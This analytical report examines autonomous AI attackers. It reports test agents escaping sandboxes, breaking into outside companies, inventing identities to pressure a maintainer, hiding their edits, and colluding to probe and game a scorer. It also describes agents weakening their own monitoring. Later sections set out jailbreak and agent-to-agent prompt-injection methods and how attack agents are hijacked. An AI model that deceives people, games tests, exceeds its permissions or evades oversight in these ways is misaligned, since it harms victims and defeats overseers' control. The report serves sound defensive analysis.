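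Several of these break-ins came to light only because the developers looked for them. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. It missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Google confirmed its break-ins four months after they happened, when it was one of the few laboratories that hadn't disclosed any, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

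A false belief explains part of what Anthropic's models did. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise is doing roughly what its testers asked. But the belief was sometimes too convenient. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real, then decided the internet wasn't real, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. To open the account it needed, it looked for an email address, then a phone number, then money to pay for the phone number. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its training to act as its developers intend. In September Anthropic reported two recurring alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness.

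AISI's findings are the hardest to attribute to a broken sandbox, because the agents stayed inside their sandboxes. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed to have no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

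All these cases come from security tests in which testers had asked for an attack on some target and removed some safeguards. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity elsewhere. Agents doing ordinary work can also overstep. SecurityWeek describes two internal incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring around them. Like breaking into an outside company, this was something nobody had asked for, but it was much less serious.

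### The argument for a separate category

Defenders use categories to predict how an attacker will behave. The case for giving AI attackers a category of their own rests on four premises, each of which removes something that defenders normally rely on:

1. No human needs to intend the harm.
2. The threat of punishment does not deter the attacker.
3. Human attention does not limit the attack.
4. The choice of target does not reveal the motive.

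If all four hold, a defender who expects such an attacker to behave like a spy, a gang or an activist will make the wrong preparations.

The premise about intent is true of the Hugging Face intrusion but not of JadePuffer, whose operator chose a victim. The premise matters in practice because it means a company can't list every possible attacker by asking who might want to harm it. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and had no quarrel with it. The security company that lost credentials to Mythos 5 was an even less predictable victim, because the agent had no information about the company until one of the company's scanners, which routinely install new software to check it, ran the malicious package.

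Punishment is a weak threat against an AI agent because nobody can fine or imprison it, and even ending its run may not matter to it. In the OpenAI test, agents recruited "sacrificial" colleagues to end their own runs early so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they worked hard to hide it, but their aim didn't change. Anthropic's internal research model stopped because it had concluded that its target was real, not because anyone had threatened it. A developer may be able to train that restraint into a model, but a victim can't rely on it.

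The evidence about attention is better. A human intruder who failed thousands of times would probably get bored or go elsewhere, and would need to sleep. Hugging Face had to use AI to read the log, which took hours instead of the days people would have needed. It tried commercial models first, but their guardrails blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Agents do have other limits, such as their computing budgets. One of the agents that started the cheating passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. Agents were also more likely to misbehave the longer they worked, so an operator can reduce the risk by giving them less time, but the victim can't control how long they run.

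The premise about motive needs the most qualification of the four. Hugging Face stores models that other companies build into their products, so an intruder there might be a spy, a thief or somebody planning to tamper with those models. It would have been hard to guess that hundreds of agents were trying to find out how a test was scored. But an agent's motive can be unusually easy to identify for anyone who has its written reasoning, as OpenAI did. Even JadePuffer's victim had some evidence of motive, because the agent explained its priorities in its code. Clark recommends that defenders use such notes. They are useful clues if defenders check them, since the agent also made an unsupported claim about backups.

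### Objections

One objection to this category is that a responsible operator always exists. Someone built the agent, gave it a task and paid for the computers, and calling the software an "adversary" may help that person avoid blame. After Meta's disclosure, a senator wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, calling the break-in "an autonomous attack" but holding Meta answerable for its safeguards, its monitoring and its rules for reducing guardrails in tests (U.S. Senate letter, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries similarly included agents' behaviour and accountability for it among the risks in their joint advice for organisations that adopt agents, according to ExecutiveGov.

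The objection is right about blame. OpenAI could have acted on warnings it had. In late June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A company that expected to pay for any damage might have been more cautious, so holding operators liable could indirectly deter these attacks. But Hugging Face could not have predicted the attack from what OpenAI wanted, so knowing which operator was liable would not have shown it what to prepare for. OpenAI wanted a test result, not anything from Hugging Face's servers, and it discovered that its models were responsible only a week after the attack had ended.

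Others say that these events were accidents. The SANS article calls the OpenAI case a classic containment failure with no external adversary, and Google does not regard its own incidents as misalignment. In NIST's terms, this would move the events from adversarial to accidental threat sources. "Accident" is a fair description of how the agents reached the internet, since people at several organisations made mistakes in their everyday work. But it doesn't describe well what the agents did next, which included trying another way in when the first one failed and inventing a colleague to vouch for them. A victim who treated this as an ordinary malfunction would leave the intruder with the passwords it had stolen.

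Risk analysts can treat such an attack as an accident when they estimate how often it will begin, and as an intrusion when they estimate the damage. The frequency depends on how many laboratories run tests like these and how often their isolation fails. The damage depends on the agent's abilities and the victim's defences. SecurityWeek reports that the American agencies NIST, CISA and NSA have published voluntary practices for "rogue AI agent incidents". The term seems to be a practical compromise, because an organisation can prepare for such an incident without first deciding whether the agent is an actor.

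The strongest objection to treating autonomous attackers as a separate category is that "autonomous" describes a method, which attackers in any other category can use. A spy agency or an activist could run an agent like JadePuffer's. Even Clark's term for JadePuffer, an "agentic threat actor", means an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent, so the actor is still the person. WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* uses the term less carefully, applying it to the agent itself and describing the agent as working "without human intervention", although Clark had told CyberScoop that a human chose the victim.

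This objection holds for the first two degrees of autonomy but not for the third, where there is no spy, criminal or activist to list. JadePuffer looks like a criminal operation run with an unusual tool, so it can be listed under organised cybercriminals without any loss to the threat model, with a note on how much the agent did by itself. The note is useful because the lost encryption key shows that an agent can defeat its own operator's purpose. A category limited to agents that attack unasked would be much smaller than the one in the five-part taxonomy, which also includes attacks with a human aim, but it would no longer overlap with the other categories.

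Victims will rarely be able to apply the narrower definition in time. Hugging Face could tell within days that an agent was attacking it, but it learned that nobody had ordered the attack only when OpenAI examined its own records. If the agents had belonged to a criminal who never came forward, Hugging Face might still not know whether anyone had ordered it. Until the operator is known, it is safer to assume that somebody wants the stolen data and will use it. Hugging Face acted as if this were the case when it revoked the credentials and called in law enforcement.

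## AI systems that attack other AI systems

In an AI-versus-AI attack, an AI system that chooses its own steps targets the guardrails, permissions or computing power of another AI system, either a model or an agent. Autonomous AI attackers have mostly targeted ordinary servers, passwords and people, so most of their attacks fall outside this category.

This category covers only cases where both the attacker and the target are AI systems. It excludes a person who jailbreaks a chatbot, because the attacker is human. It also excludes an agent that copies a bank's customer records, even if the bank runs a chatbot, because the agent is targeting the records. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, but they were mostly looking for information about a test, and the company's models were not their main target.

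Who is harmed by an attack on an AI system depends on what the attacker wants. Some attackers want an answer that the guardrails are meant to block, which mostly harms the people they later use it against. Others want an AI agent's permissions, and the agent's owner may lose data, money or control of their software. An attacker may also want only the computing power, which the owner then has to pay for.

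The evidence varies in strength. In a laboratory test, researchers run both the attacker and the target. In a demonstration, they show that an attack would work on a real product, usually by testing it on their own copy. In a real attack, someone attacks a system without permission.

### Forbidden output

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in private notes before they answer, can persuade other models to ignore their guardrails. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested four of them against nine widely used models, using 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven areas such as cybercrime, poison and weapons. For each request, every attacker had a ten-turn conversation with every target to try to get an answer, with no human involvement after the conversation began. Three models scored the 25,200 replies from 0 to 5,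 where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

The study's headline success rate of 97.14 per cent is the share of requests, 68 of 70, on which at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target reached a score of 5. A request counts as a success even if the other 35 pairings failed on it, so the rate does not measure the chance that an AI attacker will get past a given model.

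A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. If each of the 36 pairings independently had a 10 per cent chance of full success on each request, at least one would succeed on about 98 per cent of requests. The real pairings were neither equal nor independent, so 10 per cent is not an estimate of the true average. *AB jailbreaking*, a study of five small, older models, reports both kinds of figure for its own method. At least one version of the attack worked on 93 per cent of requests on average, but a single version worked only 55.7 per cent of the time.

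Hagendorff and colleagues' results for individual models are more informative than the headline:

| Model | Role | Requests with at least one full success, out of 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
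| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 | 2.86% |

These figures also cover several attempts at each request. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a fully harmful answer to only two requests, even though four attackers tried each one. For a company that runs a single chatbot, the relevant row is the one for its own model. Someone who wants the forbidden answer can go to whichever model is weakest, so the headline figure better reflects that person's chances of getting it. One developer's good guardrails therefore protect its own product but do little to keep the information out of reach.

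The attacks' success depended on the conversations, since the requests rarely worked when the researchers sent them directly to the targets. In that control test, DeepSeek-V3 gave fully harmful answers most often, on three of the 70 requests, compared with 63 when the reasoning models made the requests. No target's average score in the control test exceeded 0.56.

The journal version (Hagendorff et al., 2026), published in February, adds a second control, in which the attacker was a model without special reasoning abilities. Only four of 900 replies in this test reached the top score, and the researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential. One weak attacker is limited evidence for that conclusion. Reasoning may be necessary, but it clearly isn't enough, because the replies drawn by Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, had an average score of 0.55, lower than the 0.885 for the attacker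 without those abilities. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plans to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. The researchers refined the attackers' instructions through extensive pretesting and included advice on persuasion and on handling refusals. The attackers mostly used the kinds of persuasion suggested in those instructions, and they did not appear able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The study still meets both conditions of an AI-versus-AI attack, because the attacking model decided what to write at each turn and adapted to the replies. But a beginner with access to a reasoning model would also need someone to supply the instructions, perhaps one of the sellers who already supply jailbreaks.

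The study also has two smaller limitations. Two of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, which could have biased their scores. Serious bias is unlikely, however, because the researchers scored 100 replies themselves and agreed closely with the judges' average. The researchers also could not check whether all the harmful instructions were correct, so some replies counted as successes may have been useless to a criminal.

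Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which better reasoning makes each new generation of models better at undermining the guardrails of others. Their experiment cannot show such a trend, because it tested one set of models at one time. The newer target models were also not consistently more or less resistant than the older ones. For example, Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, resisted far more requests than Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025.

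The attacker and target models in the study are now old; by the summer of 2026, developers were testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. A newer attacker would probably argue better, but a newer target may be harder to persuade, so the study's success rates can't be applied to current models. Its defensive result may last longer. When the researchers attached a fixed safety reminder to every message to the targets, only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages produced a fully harmful answer. They did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder would make a model refuse.

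### Control of another agent's permissions

Someone who gains control of an agent can use whatever access its owner has given it, which may include the ability to start other agents.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, demonstrated how an attacker can use one AI agent to start another. The target was the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which programmers use to build agents. One agent in the repository sorted proposed changes, which anyone on the internet could submit. Only trusted members of the project could start the more powerful agents, but the sorting agent posted its comments from an account with trusted-member status. Lisichkin wrote a proposal that led the sorting agent to post a comment, and that comment started one of the more powerful agents in a way he controlled.

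In Lisichkin's test, this gave him an access token that could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and make a harmful change look as if a reviewer had approved it. He could not add the change to the software himself, because a human maintainer still had to accept it. For that reason, Google decided that the finding did not qualify for a reward, but it credited Lisichkin and strengthened the repository's defences. Soon after his first discovery, Google added another pair of automated processes with a similar weakness. These held more valuable credentials, though Lisichkin couldn't tell from outside how much access the credentials would give.

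Pillar calls this the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production environment. The flaw was in a real repository, but Lisichkin carried out the attack in a laboratory copy, so it is a demonstration. A human researcher found the route, wrote the text and chose the steps, so it also wasn't an AI-versus-AI attack. The sorting agent passed on a message but chose nothing about the attack, so it was a target that the attacker then used as a tool.

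The demonstration is still relevant to AI-versus-AI attacks because an AI attacker could have written the same proposal. Google had restricted who could start its powerful agents, but the restriction failed because one agent counted as a trusted person. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, and requiring a check that injected text cannot forge before one agent can start a more powerful one. These measures would work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

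A real campaign earlier in the year came closer to meeting both conditions. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw on the code-sharing site GitHub attacked at least seven public software projects, including some run by Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) traced the campaign for the security company StepSecurity.

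Most of the attacks exploited automated build scripts that ran a stranger's code with the project's own permissions, and did not involve any AI on the victim's side. In the worst one, the attacker stole a credential from Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used it to take over the repository and delete several years of releases. Sharma says in one passage that the account managed to run its own code in at least four projects, and in another that it did so in at least six.

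The account also attacked AI systems four times and failed each time. In two of the attempts, it tried to get an AI code reviewer at the ambient-code project to alter a file. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recognised both attempts and warned the maintainers. Its permitted tools would not have let it make the changes anyway. The other two attempts targeted the AI that assigns incoming bug reports to the right team at Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog's Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that Claude ignored the injected instructions both times.

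Earlier that day, the account had exploited an ordinary script in another Datadog project, although it only managed to add a harmless change. In this campaign, the AI systems resisted better than the conventional automation around them. But four attempts are a small sample, and the attempts were poorly made. In one of them, at Datadog, the account tried to give control of the code to a user who didn't exist, which would have achieved nothing even if Claude had obeyed.

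Pillar Security's profile of the campaign describes another route, in which a single plain-language prompt instructs a developer's own AI assistant to do the damage. An assistant hijacked this way would also be an AI target.

Whether the attacker was an AI is less certain. Hamsen and colleagues call it an AI agent, though one caption says more cautiously that it "claimed" to be one. The account's published description of its methods and its log of recent activity support the claim, but whoever ran the account wrote or controlled both. Hackerbot-claw's pace doesn't settle whether it was an AI, because a person with an AI assistant could easily have worked as fast. It made six attempts on one project over 18 hours and waited 18 minutes between two attempts at Datadog, whereas JadePuffer's agent corrected a failed login in 31 seconds.

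Sharma treats the campaign as a sign that "we're entering an era where AI agents attack other AI agents". StepSecurity sells a product that blocks this sort of attack, and the article advertises it several times. If the account's description of itself was true, though, these four attempts were AI-versus-AI attacks, as Sharma says, with Claude models on both sides.

### Why the number of attempts matters

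Claude refused four times, but it might not have refused a hundredth attempt. Hamsen and colleagues cite estimates from the developer's documentation that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 21.7 per cent chance of a successful prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7 per cent chance against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the chance is 58.4 per cent after only ten attempts.

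If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an injection would work against Opus 4.6 about once in 400 attempts and against Haiku 4.5 about once in 12. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts on Opus 4.6 would then have about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Few people would keep rewriting a message after several hundred failures, but an agent might if its operator were willing to pay for the computing.

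Whether the attacker is an AI matters mainly because an AI can send many more messages than a person and adapt each one to the target's last reply. The target's chance of resisting any single message may be the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Treating the attempts as independent gives only a rough estimate of the attacker's overall chance of success. A model that detects one kind of trick will probably detect similar ones, and an attacker that learns from its failures may do better than the estimate.

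Defenders can also stop an attacker before it reaches 1,000 attempts. Hackerbot-claw had to open a new public issue for each of its attempts on Datadog's agent, and several hundred of those would have been easy to notice. Blocking an account after its first few suspicious messages could take away most of an AI attacker's advantage, though it does little against a person who gives up early anyway. It works less well if the attacker can keep opening new accounts.

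### Computing power

The model behind an agent that attacks thousands of systems costs money to run. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an attack agent that uses other people's models. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and during the summer the agent's operators sent it their complete instructions, apparently expecting a working model to carry them out.

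*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes instructions that told an AI model to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. The instructions came with about 74 tools and a jailbreak that presented stealing secrets as normal programming work.

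Buyers of stolen model access usually want the model to answer their prompts, but Symantec's researchers found that in this agent the stolen model "plans and drives the attack". The model's owner pays for the computing, while the operators stay anonymous and avoid bans by AI providers. If the victim has a paid commercial account, an attack of 100,000 steps could presumably run up a large bill before anyone noticed.

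The agent only partly fits the definition of an AI-versus-AI attack, because the target becomes the attacker. The operators can find their first model with an ordinary scanning program, so the first theft needs no AI attacker. The hijacked model is then an AI attacker, but the websites and databases it attacks are ordinary targets. If it went on to find and take over another exposed model, both the attacker and the target would be AI systems. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent does search for such models. It could therefore spread from one victim's model to the next, with each victim paying for part of the search.

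Nobody saw the agent carry out its instructions, because the decoy recorded them but ran none of the tools. Symantec therefore learned what the operators wanted, but not what their agent could achieve. The case is stronger evidence of intent than any demonstration, since the operators were criminals attempting a real attack, but it is weak evidence of harm because the only known victim was a decoy.

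The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from outsiders looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. The total doesn't show how many visitors were AI agents, because a simple program can make all of these requests.

Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a real case of this sort of theft, in which an attacker took over an AI gateway, a server that connects a company's software to paid models. The gateway later contacted computers used for mining cryptocurrency. The attack can be explained without an AI attacker. Ordinary criminals have long hijacked servers of all kinds to mine cryptocurrency, and they may have treated the AI gateway like any other server.

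### Friendly Fire and ARTEX

Two demonstrations from 2026 don't meet the definition, though they look like AI systems attacking each other. In the first, Friendly Fire, presented in AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that an attacker could turn agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against their own users while the agents were doing defensive security work. The attacker could then run programs of their choice on the user's computer.

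In Friendly Fire, two human researchers attacked an AI system. One could also call the hijacked agent the attacker, since it harms the user, but the user is a person or a company, so the case still doesn't meet the definition. Like Lisichkin's work, Friendly Fire demonstrates how humans can take control of an agent's permissions.

Defensive agents are a likely target for future AI attackers. They have to read hostile material as part of their job, and their owners may have given them wide access so that they can investigate. Hackerbot-claw already tried something similar in February, when it attacked a code reviewer that was there partly to catch bad changes.

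The other demonstration involves ARTEX, a tool whose AI agents search for weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them. Security testers can use it legitimately, but criminals use it too. Attackers can set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, 1,608 of them live and open to the public internet at the time. In November, the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government and healthcare. In one set of attacks, they copied the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms.

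Those attacks had an AI attacker and, as far as anyone has reported, ordinary targets. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026), a consultant at the Danish company Baldur Security, made the AI attacker the target. He told his own copy of ARTEX to attack Baldur's website, where he had set traps for it. In one test, ARTEX followed a misleading address back to the machine it was running on and began to scan itself, which wasted its operator's money.

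In another test, ARTEX found a program that Joensen had left for it, correctly suspected a trap and refused to run it. Joensen changed the trap to send ARTEX a series of false error messages. ARTEX eventually ran the program, which gave Joensen control of its working environment. The operator's keys and the tool's control panel were in the same place, with nothing separating them from the agents.

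The self-scan comes closest to an AI-versus-AI attack, since an AI system attacked an AI system. But the attacker and the target were the same installation, and the definition requires *another* AI system. (Gemini 2.5 Flash also targeted itself in the jailbreak study, but there one copy tried to persuade a separate copy.) The self-scan is better described as a malfunction that a human caused on purpose. When Joensen took control of ARTEX, the target was an AI system, but the attacker was Joensen.

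Joensen's takeover was one documented run with one model, GLM-5.3. NebuSec, an AI security company, published stronger evidence from its own tests on the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that NebuSec built six decoy services and got ARTEX to run the company's code in 33 of 36 attempts, once in 27 seconds. A seventh decoy worked in all eight runs. NebuSec chose the scenarios itself, so the figures don't measure how often a decoy would work against a criminal's agent in practice.

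ARTEX did much better against direct prompt injections. NebuSec planted eight, and the agent downloaded seven of them and obeyed none. Claude likewise rejected hackerbot-claw's direct instructions, while Google's sorting agent followed a request that looked like part of its normal work. An agent that refuses direct injections in a test may therefore still be easy to hijack, and a developer who tests only with direct injections will overestimate its security.

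Both sets of ARTEX tests suggest that AI attackers, like other agents, are vulnerable because they act on material they find in places their operator doesn't control. A company could exploit this by running an AI system that detects an intruding agent and builds traps for it during the intrusion. The victim's system would then be attacking another AI system, and this would fit the definition because it doesn't depend on which side is in the right.

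### Which cases meet the definition

| Case | Who chose the steps | What they attacked | Evidence | AI-versus-AI attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak study by Hagendorff and colleagues | Reasoning models with detailed human instructions | The guardrails of nine models | Laboratory test | Yes |
| Google repository | A human researcher | Two agents, one through the other | Demonstration in a copy | No |
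| Hackerbot-claw's attempts on AI reviewers | An account that claimed to be an AI | Claude-based agents at two projects | Real attacks, all refused | Yes, if the claim is true |
| Symantec's agent | The operators, then a hijacked model | Exposed models and ordinary websites | Real attempt on a decoy | Only if a hijacked model takes over another |
| Friendly Fire | Human researchers | Defensive agents | Demonstration | No |
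| ARTEX scanning itself | ARTEX, misled by a human | Its own installation | Demonstration | No |
| ARTEX running planted code | Human researchers | ARTEX | Demonstration | No |

Only the laboratory study clearly qualifies, so the definition may be too strict. A looser definition could cover any attack that passes from one AI system to another, which would include the Google case. There is some reason to include it, because the owner of the second agent has the same problem whether the first agent was an attacker or only passed on a human's instructions. The owner may also never find out which it was, because the owner can't tell from an injected instruction who wrote it.

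The looser definition would count attacks as "AI-versus-AI" whether a person or a model did the work, losing the distinction that matters most for predicting attacks. Lisichkin had to study the repository, form a theory and rewrite his text when the agent ignored it. A human attacker can do this for only a few targets at a time, so the number of such attacks depends on how many skilled people want to carry them out. If a model can do the same work, the number depends on computing budgets and on how quickly defenders block repeated attempts. Counting the two kinds of attack together would make it impossible to see when attackers switched from doing this work themselves to using models.

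Investigators could avoid much of the argument by recording separately who chose the steps of the attack and which system was attacked. They can often identify the target quickly from the victim's logs. The attacker may stay unknown, as it did for five days after Hugging Face announced its break-in, and recording "unknown" is more useful than guessing from an account's description of itself.

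## Whether skill and resources still tell attackers apart

Investigators who don't know who carried out an attack often treat its quality as a clue. Custom malware and a long list of well-defended victims used to suggest a state, since few other attackers could pay for the staff needed. Several security companies and governments now think this clue is less reliable because AI gives lesser attackers the reach of states.

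### The levelling claim

Anthropic made the claim most directly in September 2026, when it wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". A hacktivist with stolen API keys, several criminals and a Russian espionage group had each kept up campaigns against many victims. In Anthropic's view, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

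If skill and resources no longer tell attackers apart, a taxonomy that ranks attackers by capability will mislead the people who use it. A small firm might prepare only for simple attacks because it expects criminals rather than spies, and the victim of an advanced attack might blame a government for the work of one person. Recorded Future's judgement that opportunists are mostly a nuisance also holds only if they can't do much.

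But the claim can mean either that lesser attackers can now do what only states could do before, or that they are catching up with states. Suppose, using invented figures, that a gang can attack 10 companies a month and an intelligence service can attack 100, and AI then multiplies both numbers by ten. The gang now has the reach the service used to have, so a defender who relies on last year's estimates will underrate it. But the service can now attack 1,000 companies, so it still ranks above the gang. Defenders should worry about the gang whether or not the ranking changes. The ranking could change only if lesser attackers gain more from AI than states do, and there is much less evidence for that.

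### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The most detailed evidence comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques. The catalogue groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing passwords. Together, the users of the 832 accounts had used AI for 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics.

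Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second six months.

They then looked for signs that might pick out the high-risk accounts:

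| Possible sign | How it related to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | Weak correlation (0.28) |
| Number of different techniques | Weak correlation (0.27) |
| Access through a chat window, an API or a coding agent | No statistically significant difference |
| Lateral movement | Average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |

A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation for skill gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before calculating the correlation, so that they weren't comparing skill partly with itself.

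The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor sign of skill, partly because beginners now use so many. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues think that using 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation five years ago.

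Using AI for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network, was the best marker of a high-risk account, but most of the accounts a defender would want to find lack it. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI for lateral movement, while 560 used it to write malware. At least a third of the accounts, or about 275, scored as medium risk or higher, and at least four in five of those did not use AI for lateral movement.

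GTG-1002, the Chinese group that had Claude do most of its intrusion work, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques under 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to its scaffolding, which let Claude link one stage of the attack to the next, while most attackers asked for help with separate tasks.

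### How much the study can show

The score partly measures how much the AI contributed, which makes its weak correlation with skill less surprising. An expert who can break into a company unaided might ask Claude only to tidy up a script, while a beginner might ask it for the whole attack. The beginner would get more points for the model's contribution, though the expert may be more dangerous. Guru and colleagues say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Their result is good evidence that unskilled people can get a lot of help from a model, but weaker evidence that they do as much damage as skilled attackers.

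The sample also contains only people who used Claude and got caught, so it may leave out the most skilled attackers. Leaving them out would narrow the range of skill in the sample and so weaken the correlation, even if skill matters a great deal among attackers in general.

A count of techniques based on an account's activity can also include ones the attacker asked for but never used. If an attacker had Claude write malware and then lost interest, that technique would still be counted. The count therefore isn't directly comparable with one that investigators make after a real break-in.

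The rise from 33 to 56 per cent has at least three possible explanations. Attackers may have started to use AI for more dangerous work. Anthropic may have become better at detecting such work, which Guru and colleagues accept as a possible factor. Or the mix of accounts with enough detail to study may have changed, since a coding agent that carries out an attack probably leaves a fuller record than a chatbot that answers questions about one.

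Guru and colleagues support the first explanation by pointing to a change in what attackers asked for. Between the two halves, searching a victim's network for user accounts rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft rose by 6.2 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. This fits a move towards work inside networks, but a company would see the same change if it had become better at spotting such work.

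Lateral movement may also work as a marker partly because of how the accounts were scored. Guru and colleagues put it among the activities with the highest risk weight, so accounts that used it may have scored higher for that reason alone. Anthropic designed the score, and nobody has yet tested it on another provider's users. Verizon published some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, but those also came from Anthropic's data.

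Despite these weaknesses, the study is useful to an AI provider deciding which accounts to investigate first. It would be a mistake to ignore an account because its user seems to know little.

### Scaffolding as the new dividing line

Anthropic suggests in its June summary that scaffolding will identify the most dangerous attackers if skill doesn't, and calls it the "more durable differentiator". This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the example of GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues did not report a measure of scaffolding for all 832 accounts, so they could not show that it predicts risk better than skill or lateral movement.

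It also did not last long. By September, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone could download a framework such as PentAGI, which reproduces much of the same scaffolding. ARTEX, which criminals have used against South Korean financial firms, does a similar job. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, gives incident responders' advice on handling "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use such frameworks.

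Downloadable scaffolding should help unskilled attackers most, since skilled ones could already build their own. The security company CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

Scaffolding may therefore still help a defender judge how fast and how far an attack will go, but it is becoming a poor clue to the attacker's identity. An attacker who writes unusually good scaffolding might stand out until somebody publishes something similar.

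### The gap in MITRE ATT&CK

Defenders use ATT&CK's codes as a common vocabulary for attack techniques. Guru and colleagues could match all their observations to entries in the catalogue, but it had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack, changes course in real time or acts without a human. GTG-1002 would look like an ordinary medium-risk attacker if it were described only with the existing codes.

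The study used version 18 of the catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026) dates version 19, which covered some uses of AI, to 28 April, five weeks before the study. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists new entries for querying public AI services, for instance to research targets, and for generating content such as phishing messages or fake audio. Hermes Codex, a personal blog, reports in *CTI Analysis* that version 19 also added GTG-1002's operation to the catalogue's list of campaigns. Glexia's *C0062* reproduces that entry, which describes human operators using Claude agents to automate the work. MITRE had recorded the campaign, but in June Anthropic still found no catalogue code for the orchestration that made it unusual.

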